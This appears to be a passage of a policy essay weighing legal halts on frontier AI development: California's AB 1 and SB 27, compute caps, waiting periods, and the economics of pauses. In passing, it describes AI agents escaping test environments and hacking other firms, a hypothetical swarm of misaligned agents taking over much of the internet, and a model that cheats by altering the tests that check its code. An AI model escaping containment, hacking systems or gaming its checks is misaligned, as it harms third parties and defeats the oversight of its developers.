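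California's AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7, is more explicit. It would let the Governor's Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Of the bills in the table, it comes closest to a power to halt development of a particular model. Bauer-Kahan's office says in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that the orders could be used to contain a critical safety incident or to obtain information about one.

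The purpose of an order to contain an incident limits both how long it lasts and what it covers. The developer can ask to resume work once it has contained the incident. If an agent based on Larch 1.5 escaped, the office could justify suspending Larch 1.5 and perhaps any training run that used the same faulty test environment. It would need a further reason to suspend Larch 2, such as evidence that the two models had the same fault.

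AB 1 would also provide the information needed for such orders. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, which would close the gap left by SB 53's definition of "deploy". State-assigned evaluators would work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research.

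### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

The SAFE AI Act draft also includes emergency powers, but its more unusual provision would apply outside emergencies. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that the two powers together would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

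A limit on growth would still allow further versions. It might let Larch 2 be somewhat more capable than Larch 1 but require Tarn to wait before building anything much stronger. Enforcing the limit through test scores would be awkward, because Tarn cannot know exactly how capable a model will be until it is trained. If Larch 2 exceeded the limit, CAISI would have to decide what Tarn could do with the trained model. Tarn could more easily plan to stay within a limit on inputs such as computing power, but inputs are a less direct measure of the danger, since better methods can produce a stronger model from the same inputs.

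Timing is also a problem, because the emergency powers would start almost immediately but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, a regulator worried about the pace of development would have only the emergency powers, which are better suited to responding to an incident than to a trend.

Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal would go further by banning superintelligence outright, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. Tarn could still make further versions below that level of capability, but somebody would have to judge before a training run whether the result would reach it. In California, State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced legislation to temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones with little human help. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that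 the package of California bills includes emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI.

A pause on AI self-improvement would not necessarily stop people from improving AI models. If Tarn's engineers designed and ran the training of Larch 2 themselves, that work might fall outside the ban. But AI systems already write code and run experiments at the leading companies, so the bill's effect would depend on how much automation counts as self-improvement.

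### How SB 27 would work

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, specifies more precisely what would slow down. Becker introduced it on the same day as AB 1, with the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as one of its sponsors. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote the fullest account, *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They want AI development to slow down and have advised one of the bill's sponsors, so their criticisms of the bill are more informative than their praise.

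The two main limits would apply to a "very large frontier developer". Tarn would qualify if it had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past twelve months, including computing and staff pay, and had trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations. Both limits would take effect on April 1, 2027.

The first limit caps the share of a developer's computing power that can go to frontier research and development, which includes training runs, experiments and AI agents doing research. Suppose the legislature set the cap at 50%, and Tarn had 70,000 of its 100,000 identical chips on research. Tarn could comply by moving 20,000 chips to other work, such as serving customers. It could also keep all 70,000 on research and buy 40,000 more chips to serve customers, because 70,000 is half of 140,000. The cap therefore restrains a company with few customers more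 than one with many, and a growing company can do more research every year without exceeding it.

The other limit is a waiting period, or deployment lag, during which a developer may not use a new model to speed up its own AI research. Dario Amodei, who has argued for slowing the frontier, has used the term "waiting period" for it. The period runs from the last change to the model's weights. If it were 90 days and Tarn finished Larch 1.5 on June 1, the rules until August 30 would be:

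- Tarn may go on training and evaluating Larch 1.5.
- Tarn may sell it to customers.
- Tarn may use it for safety and security work.
- Tarn may not use it to automate frontier AI research, or use its output to materially improve the design or training of frontier models.

Tarn could still train Larch 2 during those 90 days, using its own engineers and older models whose waiting periods had ended. Lifland and colleagues expect the cap to slow development at once, while the waiting period would matter most once AI did most of the research, because each new model would then have to wait before it could help build the next.

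If the 90 days are counted from the last change to the weights, then on a literal reading, a safety patch that retrained Larch 1.5 would restart the 90-day period for the patched version. Tarn might then prefer to keep the unpatched version in its research department, since that version's 90 days had already run. Adding a separate classifier would not restart the period, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The legislature could solve this by exempting repairs, but it would then need a test for what counts as a repair.

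From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the pace of progress in other ways or make developers spend a minimum share of their computing on safety. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter. Before imposing limits, it would have to make formal findings and review less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The trigger would be a finding that AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' ability to control it, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026).

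Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reviews the text in *RTFB* (2026) and says these powers could extend to absolute limits on capability. With such a limit, a law that controls the pace of development would forbid any further version above a certain level. The required findings would be Tarn's main protection against a regulator that slowed development simply because it could.

### What SB 27 leaves open

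The bill as introduced leaves blank the percentage for the cap, the length of the waiting period and the share of revenue used to calculate fines, so no one can say how much it would slow developers down. A 95% cap with a one-week wait would barely affect Tarn, while a 20% cap with a one-year wait would change its whole business. Lifland and colleagues think the bill might provide an extra year, but call that estimate quite optimistic.

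Lifland and colleagues mainly object to the exemption for models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, which have no waiting period. As training methods improve, a small new model can outperform a large old one. Tarn could train a compact model just under the threshold and use it to work on Larch 2 the same day. They believe such a model could already outperform the older, larger models that would be available under a waiting period of several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

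The $1 billion test counts spending on research into models above the same 10^25-operation threshold, so a company that moved its research to smaller models might escape the cap as well. Newsom made a similar complaint about SB 1047, that a threshold based on computing power can miss a capable small model. Lowering the threshold would bring more models under the waiting period, while removing it could mean tracking every minor experimental model that a company trains. A test based on what a model can do for AI research would fit the purpose better, but it would require evaluations that the regulator could trust.

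Enforcement looks slow compared with the pace of development the bill is meant to control. Developers would report monthly on their models' capabilities and how they divide their computing power, and would include staff surveys on how much AI speeds up the work. Independent checks of those reports would become mandatory only on October 1, 2028, eighteen months after the cap takes effect, and the regulator could not audit developers itself until then. Each developer could also choose whichever method of measuring its computing gives the lowest research share. Lifland and colleagues warn that a large developer could also get around the limits if start-ups did research with its newest model and the results got back to it.

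The attorney general could seek injunctions and fines of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day. A developer competing for a very valuable lead might accept a fine of $1 million a day, so whether the law deters anyone could depend on the unspecified percentage.

Mowshowitz endorses the bill but says that a year earlier he would have feared poor or overly aggressive implementation. He reports that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator, worries about caps on a fraction of computing power but supports other parts. A draft of the federal Great American AI Act would bar states from specifically regulating AI model development for three years, and Newsweek notes that it could conflict with some of California's proposals. California's legislature begins its main work on January 4, 2027, under a new governor, Xavier Becerra.

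### Stolen models and escaped agents

Sponsors and campaigners give several reasons for acting before release, and some of those reasons justify much narrower orders than others. Representative Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, says companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Her reason supports testing before release, but not stopping Tarn from working on Larch 2 in the meantime.

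A model can be stolen before it is released, which is a reason to intervene earlier. SB 1047 therefore required security measures before training began, and Hashim praises the security provisions in Anthropic's draft, although he dislikes most of the rest. But the risk of theft does not justify stopping all further versions, because the existing weights would stay on Tarn's servers and could still be stolen.

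The risk does support a condition that Tarn not train a model more dangerous than it can protect. If no company could keep a certain kind of model from a hostile government's hackers, the condition would in effect ban that kind of model until security improved. Opponents can reply that a rival government may build its own model anyway, so a halt would give up the benefits of having one without keeping the capability from that government. The reply is stronger if rivals are close to matching the model than if they are far behind and could get the capability much sooner by stealing it.

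Accidents in training and testing dominated the debate after July 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, quotes her complaint that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". In September, a coalition of groups asked Senate leaders to require independent evaluation of models before internal as well as external use, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). In November, Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lost control of models it was developing and had not disclosed the episode promptly.

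A law regulating release would come too late to prevent harms like these, but the incidents are a weaker reason to stop further versions in general. The natural remedy is to stop the dangerous activity, such as running agents with weak containment, until the developer makes it safe. If the test environment was at fault, an order against Larch 2's training might not solve the problem, since Tarn could still run Larch 1 in the same environment.

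OpenAI said the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack had prompted its models to pursue advanced exploitation in order to measure their hacking ability. An opponent of halts can fairly say that somebody has to run such tests, and could also cite Bonta's lawsuit as a sign that existing law can already punish a careless developer. Damages and fines may make developers more careful, but they come after the harm. Regulators also cannot punish an accident they never hear about, and Bauer-Kahan's office points out that it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met SB 53's threshold for reporting.

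### Models that build their successors

Internal use is the most direct reason to limit development, because the concern is the next version itself. If Larch 1.5 does much of the work on Larch 2, and Larch 2 does most of the work on Larch 3, Tarn's staff have less time to understand each model before it helps build the next.

Becker says capabilities are "outpacing our ability to control" AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke beside him at the bill's launch, told reporters that companies skip basic safety practices because they fear falling behind (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another of the bill's sponsors, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he stresses that this is very uncertain.

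Adler's argument supports a rule that binds every large developer but is narrower than a stop on all further versions. If the worry is that AI does too much of the research too soon after its own training, a waiting period and required human oversight address it directly, and Tarn's engineers can continue to build Larch 2. There is a case for a complete stop only where such limits fail, for example if Tarn could not tell which parts of Larch 2 its AI systems had designed, or if nobody could check that Tarn was observing the waiting period.

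Opponents can challenge the forecast, because a prediction about next year is weaker evidence than a past accident. They can also argue that the newest model may be the best tool for finding faults in the next one. SB 27 allows for this by exempting safety and security work from the waiting period. But the exemption may be hard to police, since a company under pressure would have a strong incentive to describe its work as safety research.

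The objection about competition is harder to answer at state level. California can regulate the leading American companies, but its waiting period would not slow a laboratory in China or apply to developers below the $1 billion threshold. A short wait reduces a developer's lead only slightly and gives evaluators time to examine each model. The longer the wait, the more its justification depends on whether rivals face a similar limit.

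### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and an order to withdraw the model cannot remove the downloaded copies. SB 1047's full shutdown reflected this limit by covering only the copies and versions that the developer controlled. A law that relies on recall after release therefore works for a model that Tarn runs on its own servers, but largely fails for one whose weights Tarn has published.

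The argument supports a check immediately before publication, though it is often used to justify regulating development. Tarn can finish Larch 2, test it and keep the weights to itself, and nothing irreversible has happened unless somebody steals them. The check has to cover the model without its safeguards, because people who have the weights can train the safeguards away. If Larch 2 failed the check, Tarn could still sell supervised access to it or keep working on a version that it might safely publish.

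Defenders of open models have good objections even to this narrower rule. Independent researchers need weights to study how a model works, and small companies can build on a published model without depending on a large company. A rule that blocked publication of every powerful model would concentrate control in the companies that already have the most computing power. These benefits are a reason to base the restriction on the harm a model could do without its safeguards, so that most models can still be published, but a mistaken release still couldn't be undone.

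## The argument that a halt wastes existing work

If a regulator stops Tarn partway through training Larch 2, Tarn will probably complain that the order throws away years of work. At its strongest, the complaint has four steps:

1. Tarn has collected data, written training code, trained part of a model, built up teams and designed tests.
2. Most of the value of these things lies in Larch 2. Larch 1 earns less as rivals release better models, so Tarn needs the next version to make the work pay.
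3. During a halt Tarn cannot use them for Larch 2, and they lose value while they wait. Chips age, engineers leave and rivals discover the same methods.
4. A halt therefore destroys something valuable, and a government should order one only to prevent a greater loss.

The conclusion is reasonable, but people go wrong when they measure the loss by what Tarn has already spent, which can be a very large sum. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million and projected $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

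### Who makes the argument

Opponents of development halts seldom argue explicitly that a halt wastes existing work. ITPro's *What would pausing AI development actually achieve?*, an article about the 2023 open letter that called for a pause, comes close when it doubts that a company with significant investments and future revenue to protect would obey an order to pause. But that is a prediction about compliance, not a reason the order would be wrong. R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* warns that a halt by one side might "erode our existing advantages" over rivals such as China. Past work created those advantages, but the warning is about a future loss. Governor Newsom's main objections to SB 1047 concerned which models and uses the bill covered, rather than wasted work.

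In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He doesn't mention the money already spent by Anthropic, even though he heads the company and it would bear the cost of a halt.

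The explicit versions of this argument are about deleting models. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has ordered companies to delete models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Straub (2023), in *Algorithmic Disgorgement is Bad for Science and Society*, objects that such orders punish society by discarding valuable data and possible scientific advances. He suggests making the material available to the public instead. That might suit a useful model trained on unlawfully obtained data, but it would be a very bad remedy for a model that is itself dangerous.

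Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, gives the fullest account of this argument. The FTC's standard wording for deletion orders covers anything derived "in whole or in part" from the unlawful data, so a company could lose a model worth billions because its training data included one unlawfully used blog post. Wilf-Townsend wants courts to ask how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data, whether the company knew, who would suffer more, and whether a milder order would work. Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, adds that deletion can burden innocent parties elsewhere in the supply chain, such as businesses that built products on the model.

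These objections are much weaker against a halt. Wilf-Townsend compares deletion to tearing down a building that strays slightly onto a neighbour's land. Courts usually refuse to order demolition if the intrusion is small, removal is expensive and the builder didn't know about the intrusion. Demolition is wasteful because it removes a building that people could have gone on using, not because of what the builder has already spent. A halt on Larch 2 is more like an order to stop construction for three months, which leaves the half-finished building in place. Tarn's customers can also go on using Larch 1.

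### Money already spent

A sunk cost is money that no present decision can recover, and the sunk cost fallacy is letting that money affect a decision about what to do next. In 1981, when Congress was considering abandoning the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project in the American South, Senator Jeremiah Denton said that ending a project after investing $1.1 billion would be an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Congress could not recover the $1.1 billion whether or not it finished the canal, so it needed to know whether the finished waterway would be worth the remaining cost.

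Suppose Tarn has spent $2 billion on Larch 2 and needs another $1 billion to finish. A fictional rival, Fell, has used a cheaper method to reach the same point for $0.2 billion. It also needs another $1 billion, and its model will be just as good. A three-month halt would cost the two companies the same, because they have the same work left and expect equally good products. A regulator that counted past spending would have to treat Tarn more leniently because it had been less efficient.

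Tarn can still fairly say that Larch 2 is nearly finished, which matters because little of the cost remains, so completing the model is a good bargain. If the order were permanent and the finished model would have been worth $5 billion, Tarn would lose $4 billion, which is the model's value minus the $1 billion Tarn no longer had to spend. Fell would lose $4 billion too. A permanent ban therefore costs far more than a pause, but the $2 billion isn't part of that calculation either.

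### What a halt really costs

Three kinds of loss do lie in the future, and a regulator should count them.

The first is idle hardware and staff. Tarn keeps paying for chips, electricity contracts and salaries while the Larch 2 run is stopped. The idle cost is the difference between what these resources would have produced on Larch 2 and what they produce elsewhere. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a limited pause in which a company moves its people to alignment (making models behave as intended) and product work instead of firing them. Tarn could also use some of the chips to serve customers. Adding the chips' fall in resale value over the same months would be double counting, since the value of the work they would have done already has to cover that fall.

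The second loss is the decay of the team's knowledge and working relationships. Engineers forget details or take other jobs, and a team that worked well together may not re-form. The size of this loss is an empirical question, but it probably grows faster than the length of the halt if people start to doubt that work will resume.

Some parts of Tarn's work decay much less than others. The saved weights do not change, and if evaluators have spent months testing a checkpoint of Larch 2, their findings still describe that checkpoint after a halt. More training would make the findings out of date sooner, because it would produce a different model to test. New attack methods can weaken old results whether or not Tarn stops.

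Existing work also has value apart from its use in the next version. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Researchers can study Larch 1 throughout a halt. Amodei is defending a slower pace and says explicitly that he doesn't mean halting training, so he isn't arguing for stopping Larch 2. But his observation about current models does weaken the second step of Tarn's argument.

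The third loss, which may be the largest, is the delay in benefits to users. If Larch 2 would help chemists find a drug, a halt makes patients wait longer for it, and resuming the work later does not help those who die in the meantime. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

A three-month halt need not delay every benefit by three months, however. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models the pacing of AI mathematically, considers a developer whose computing power keeps growing during a pause. When work resumes, the developer has more computing power than before and moves through later stages faster. Let computing power grow at a constant rate *γ*, and let the halt last *δ*. Rearranging the paper's equation gives the delay to a milestone that the developer would otherwise have reached at time *τ* after the halt began:

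delay = (1/*γ*) × ln[1 + e^(−*γτ*) × (e^(*γδ*) − 1)]

If Tarn's computing power doubles every year and the halt lasts three months, a milestone due on the day of the order arrives three months late. One due a year later arrives about 1.6 months late, and one due after two years about 0.8 months late. Tarn catches up only if it keeps adding chips during the halt. A company that cancels its orders, or whose investors lose patience, will not catch up so quickly.

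### When a halt is worth it

A halt is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than these three losses together:

(cut in probability of harm) × (size of harm) > idle cost + decay + delayed benefits

Suppose that Tarn has spent $2 billion on Larch 2, and that a three-month halt would cost $0.9 billion: $0.3 billion in idle resources, $0.2 billion in decay and $0.4 billion in delayed benefits. Suppose also that the harm the regulator fears, perhaps a large cyberattack by escaped agents, would cost $100 billion. These numbers are invented, but $100 billion is not extravagant. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

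| Case | Expected harm prevented | Cost of the halt | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The halt cuts the probability of harm by one percentage point | $1.0 billion | $0.9 billion | Yes |
| The halt cuts it by half a point | $0.5 billion | $0.9 billion | No |
| Half a point, but Tarn finds other work for all its chips and staff | $0.5 billion | $0.6 billion | No |
| Half a point, but the harm would be $200 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.9 billion | Yes |

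The break-even point in the first case is a cut of 0.9 percentage points. The table does not include the $2 billion, so the answers would be the same if that figure were $200 million or $20 billion.

No regulator can measure such a probability to within half a percentage point, but the calculation still helps a regulator decide which facts to look for. If Tarn's agents have just escaped from a test and nobody knows why, it may be plausible that a halt would cut the probability by several points. If officials are merely uneasy about how fast AI is advancing, they may struggle to show that stopping a single company for three months would cut it by even one point.

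The reduction in risk from a halt is also different from the risk itself. Suppose that Larch 2 has a 10% chance of causing the harm. If Tarn waits the three months and then resumes exactly as before, the chance may still be 10%, and the halt will only have postponed the harm. To justify the order, the regulator has to expect an improvement during the halt, such as better containment, a test that finds the fault or a safer training method.

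### Tarn's losses and society's losses

The cost to Tarn would differ from the cost to society. Suppose Larch 2 would have earned Tarn $500 million in profit during the three months. Without it, some customers buy from rivals, whose profits rise by $400 million. Society loses the remaining $100 million of profit, plus whatever customers lose by paying more, using a worse product or going without.

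A halt that seems very long to a company can therefore seem very short to everyone else. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that such a delay, with other research continuing, would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Useful capabilities would presumably arrive only a little later too. If he is right, society lost few benefits because of the delay but also gained little time.

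Some of what a company loses to rivals matters to others too. If Tarn's customers move to a developer with weaker safeguards, the halt reduces the probability of harm by less than the regulator hoped. If they move to a foreign company, a government may reasonably care about the lost lead for security reasons. These are good objections to halting Tarn alone, but they concern who gets ahead, and they would apply equally if Tarn had spent almost nothing on Larch 2.

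A halt on every developer avoids lost sales but increases the delay, since customers cannot buy the next generation of models from anyone. It may also protect the companies already ahead. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' fear that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up. If only Tarn had to stop, smaller firms would have three months to close the gap, but if they had to stop too, Tarn would keep its lead and its customers might go on paying higher prices.

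Tarn's own calculation can also be wrong in the opposite direction. If the company is worth $50 billion, its shareholders cannot lose more than that, however much damage Larch 2 does. Cutting the probability of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point is therefore worth $1 billion to society but at most $0.5 billion to the shareholders. Tarn could then rationally refuse a halt that would be good for everyone else.

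### The next investment

The argument from past spending is stronger when it is about future investment. Today's order cannot recover Tarn's $2 billion, but it can affect whether anyone puts $2 billion into the next project. Investors who see regulators stop expensive projects without warning will demand higher returns or invest elsewhere. Wilf-Townsend makes this point about deletion, arguing that if a trivial breach could lead to the deletion of a company's main models, it would make no sense to build them, even where they would do much more good than harm. Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, raised a similar worry about programmers when she opposed SB 1047's shutdown duty.

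This deterrence is a drawback of halts in general, so a regulator should add it to the other drawbacks of any particular one. It is smaller when halts are predictable. If an order can last at most three months and follows only from a failed test that Tarn knew about in advance, investors can put a price on the risk, and Tarn can plan other work for its chips. Neither is possible if an official can stop any project for any reason. Some of the deterrence is also welcome, because investors who expect regulators to stop poorly secured training runs have a reason to pay for better security before a run starts.

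### Keeping options open

A regulator can wait, learn more and decide again, but the calculation so far treats a halt as a one-time choice. Economists have studied the value of being able to wait and reconsider.

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered the choice between developing wild land and preserving it. Development is irreversible, but people who preserve the land can still develop it later. If they expect to learn more about the land's worth, waiting has additional value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can postpone an irreversible investment holds something like a financial option, which it gives up when it invests.

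Suppose Tarn is deciding whether to publish the weights of Larch 2. There is a 90% chance that publication is safe and brings $2 billion of benefits, and a 10% chance that it does $10 billion of damage. Publishing today is worth $0.8 billion on average (0.9 × 2 minus 0.1 × 10). Now suppose three months of tests would show for certain whether the model is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefits by $0.1 billion. Tarn would then publish the model only if it was safe, so waiting would be worth $1.71 billion on average (0.9 × 1.9). Learning whether the model is safe before deciding more than doubles the expected value. If the tests could not show whether the model is safe, waiting would only lose some of the benefits.

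The reasoning applies most strongly to irreversible steps, such as publishing weights. In Fortune (2024), Yoshua Bengio gives the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate images of child sexual abuse, although the developer's terms forbade it. Option value supports halting training only if something irreversible could happen before release, such as the model being stolen or escaping, or if knowledge of how to build the model would spread.

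Opponents of a halt can use the same theory, because a halt may also have irreversible effects. A team may break up for good, a hostile country may take the lead, and patients may die. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban. Since uncertainty makes waiting more attractive to companies too, an unpredictable regulator may cause Tarn's investors to delay investing long after the order has lapsed.

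Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the fear of a permanent ban is misplaced. She compares it to the fear of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is so beneficial, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it, and they are as able to decide to develop it later as they are now. Her argument is reasonable for a three-month order, since Tarn, its investors and its customers would all press for work to resume. It is weaker for a halt without an end date, because a regulator may get more blame for a disaster it allowed than for a cure it delayed. An order that lapses unless the regulator produces new evidence would address much of this worry.

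### When the next version is the repair

A stronger objection than wasted money is that the next version may fix the fault. Suppose Larch 1 sometimes helps users break into other people's computers. Tarn has found the cause, and Larch 1.5, which is almost ready, no longer does this. An order against all further versions would stop Tarn from finishing and releasing Larch 1.5 while Larch 1 stayed on the market.

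The cost of such an order grows with every month it lasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes a simple version of this result. If computing power is not growing and the developer learns nothing during a pause, the pause only adds exposure to danger, in proportion to its length. If the fault in Larch 1 causes $50 million of damage a month, a three-month halt adds $150 million to the $0.9 billion cost in the earlier example. At $1.05 billion, a one-percentage-point cut in the probability of the larger harm no longer justifies the halt.

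This is a real possibility. The June withdrawal ended because Anthropic repaired a safeguard, and China's article 14 lists more training as a remedy for a faulty model. A regulator could avoid the damage by withdrawing Larch 1 as well, but then its users would have neither version, and Tarn still could not fix it.

The objection is weaker against stopping Larch 2. A new base model may have fewer known faults than the old one, but it will probably also have abilities that nobody has tested. Tarn can often repair Larch 1 without Larch 2. Any faults in Larch 2 harm no customers while it is unreleased, so fixing them is less urgent unless Tarn's staff are already using it.

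### Exemptions for safety fixes

The natural reply is that an order can halt further versions but exempt safety fixes. Courts already follow a similar principle, cited by Wilf-Townsend, that an injunction should be "no broader than necessary" to cure the harm a violation caused. If the danger comes from Larch 2's growing ability to hack computers, forbidding Tarn to repair Larch 1 would not reduce that danger.

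Some fixes are easy to exempt from a halt. Tarn can block dangerous requests with a separate classifier, monitor accounts more closely or remove a tool the model has been misusing. None of this changes the model's weights, so an inspector can check fairly easily that Larch 1 is no more capable than before.

Retraining is much harder to classify. Suppose that when Larch 1 writes software, it cheats by altering the tests that check its work instead of fixing the program. Tarn trains it to stop. The model is now more honest, but also a better programmer, because it now has to solve the problems it used to avoid. Better programming may also make it a better hacker. Tarn could sincerely describe the same training run as a safety fix or as an upgrade.

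One way to draw the line is by purpose. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's promise not to use a frontier model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" for 14 days after training it. Häggström, a mathematician, thinks 14 days is absurdly short. Even with a much longer period, someone would have to decide what the research was aimed at. Tarn knows why it started a project, but an inspector has only the code, the data and Tarn's explanation to go on.

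A regulator could instead look at which teams are working. Irving notes that a company pausing voluntarily can define the pause to fit its existing teams, which reduces disruption. Tarn might stop its pre-training group and let its safety group continue. An outside regulator could copy that division, which would be easy to inspect at first. But Tarn could transfer its best engineers to the safety group, and staff moved to product work might spend the halt building a much stronger Larch 1.5.

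The most promising test measures how the retraining changes the model. Tarn would submit Larch 1 before and after the retraining, and evaluators would check that the fault was gone and that scores on listed dangerous abilities had not risen by more than a small margin. Nobody would have to guess at motives, but the tests would have to be good. Random variation may push a harmless patch over the margin, and a patch that improves an ability nobody thought to test will pass. A fault that is already hurting people could also stay in place while the evaluators work.

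Whether the regulator should risk delaying a useful repair or allowing a harmful one depends on whether the model is in use. If Larch 1 is in use and its fault is causing serious damage, Tarn should be free to install the repair at once and submit it for testing afterwards, because delay would prolong the harm to known victims and the regulator can order Tarn to restore the old weights. If Larch 2 is still in training, Tarn should first have to show that the proposed fix will not make it more dangerous. This might delay a useful repair by a few weeks, but no customer is waiting for it.

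## Whether the time gained makes AI safer

A halt only postpones the danger unless somebody uses the time to learn how to reduce it. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of how long society should delay a risky technology. The delay they recommend depends largely on where knowledge of the danger comes from.

### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, but each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If a disaster comes, some industries that adopted the new technology cannot switch back.

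In slightly simplified notation, an industry should adopt the new technology when

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*) + (*D* − *N*)/(*ρ* − *h*)]

*N* and *O* are the industry's yearly output with the new and the old technology, and *D* is the yearly damage after a disaster. *μ* is the probability that the new technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and *η* is the probability that the industry could not switch back. The old technology improves at rate *g* and the new one at rate *h*, and *ρ* is the discount rate. The left side is the yearly gain from adopting now, and the right side is the expected loss from being stuck with the new technology after a disaster.

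Suppose an industry produces 100 a year with the old technology and 120 with the new one, and a disaster would do damage of 240 a year. Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrative values are *μ* = 20%, *λ* = 5%, *η* = 50%, *ρ* = 4%, *g* = 2% and *h* = 2.6%. The industry would gain 20 a year by adopting, but the expected loss is about 68, so it should wait until the probability of disaster has fallen below about 6%.

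With these values, the best path to full adoption across the economy takes about 40 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, the best path takes almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage.

These results support halting deployment much more directly than halting development. In the model, the new technology keeps improving while industries wait to use it, and it harms nobody until they do. Tarn could therefore keep training Larch 2 while its customers waited. The model leaves out theft of the weights and escape during testing, which are the main reasons for stopping development.

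The case for waiting also assumes that people learn about a technology over time, at the same rate no matter how few industries use it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. But they acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, and they advise caution about their conclusions.

### Learning by use

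The economist Joshua Gans changes that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) and gets nearly the opposite result. In his model, a regulator discovers harm only when people use the AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. The model has two periods. Full use brings a benefit *b* in each period and, if the AI is harmful, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The AI is harmful with probability *μ*, and the regulator gives the second period a weight of *δ*.

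If the regulator can withdraw a harmful AI after the first period, it should allow full use when

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* > 0, or equivalently *μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*)

(The working paper prints a minus sign in the last denominator, but its own payoff formula gives a plus.)

Suppose the benefit is $1 billion, the damage is $4 billion and *δ* is 0.9. A regulator who could learn nothing should forbid the AI if the probability of harm exceeded 25%, but one who learns from use should allow it up to about 39%. If the probability is 30%, allowing the AI loses $0.2 billion on average in the first period, but the second period is worth $0.63 billion because the regulator will by then have withdrawn the AI if it was harmful.

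The result changes when nobody can undo adoption. With the same numbers, immediate full use is best only if the probability of harm is below about 15%. A somewhat pessimistic regulator may still want limited use as an experiment.

Gans notes that laboratory testing works for medicines and many physical products but may miss harms that depend on how people respond. A social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once millions of people use it. Such harms may appear only in use, which is a reason to prefer a limited release of Larch 1 to a long ban, provided that Tarn can withdraw the model.

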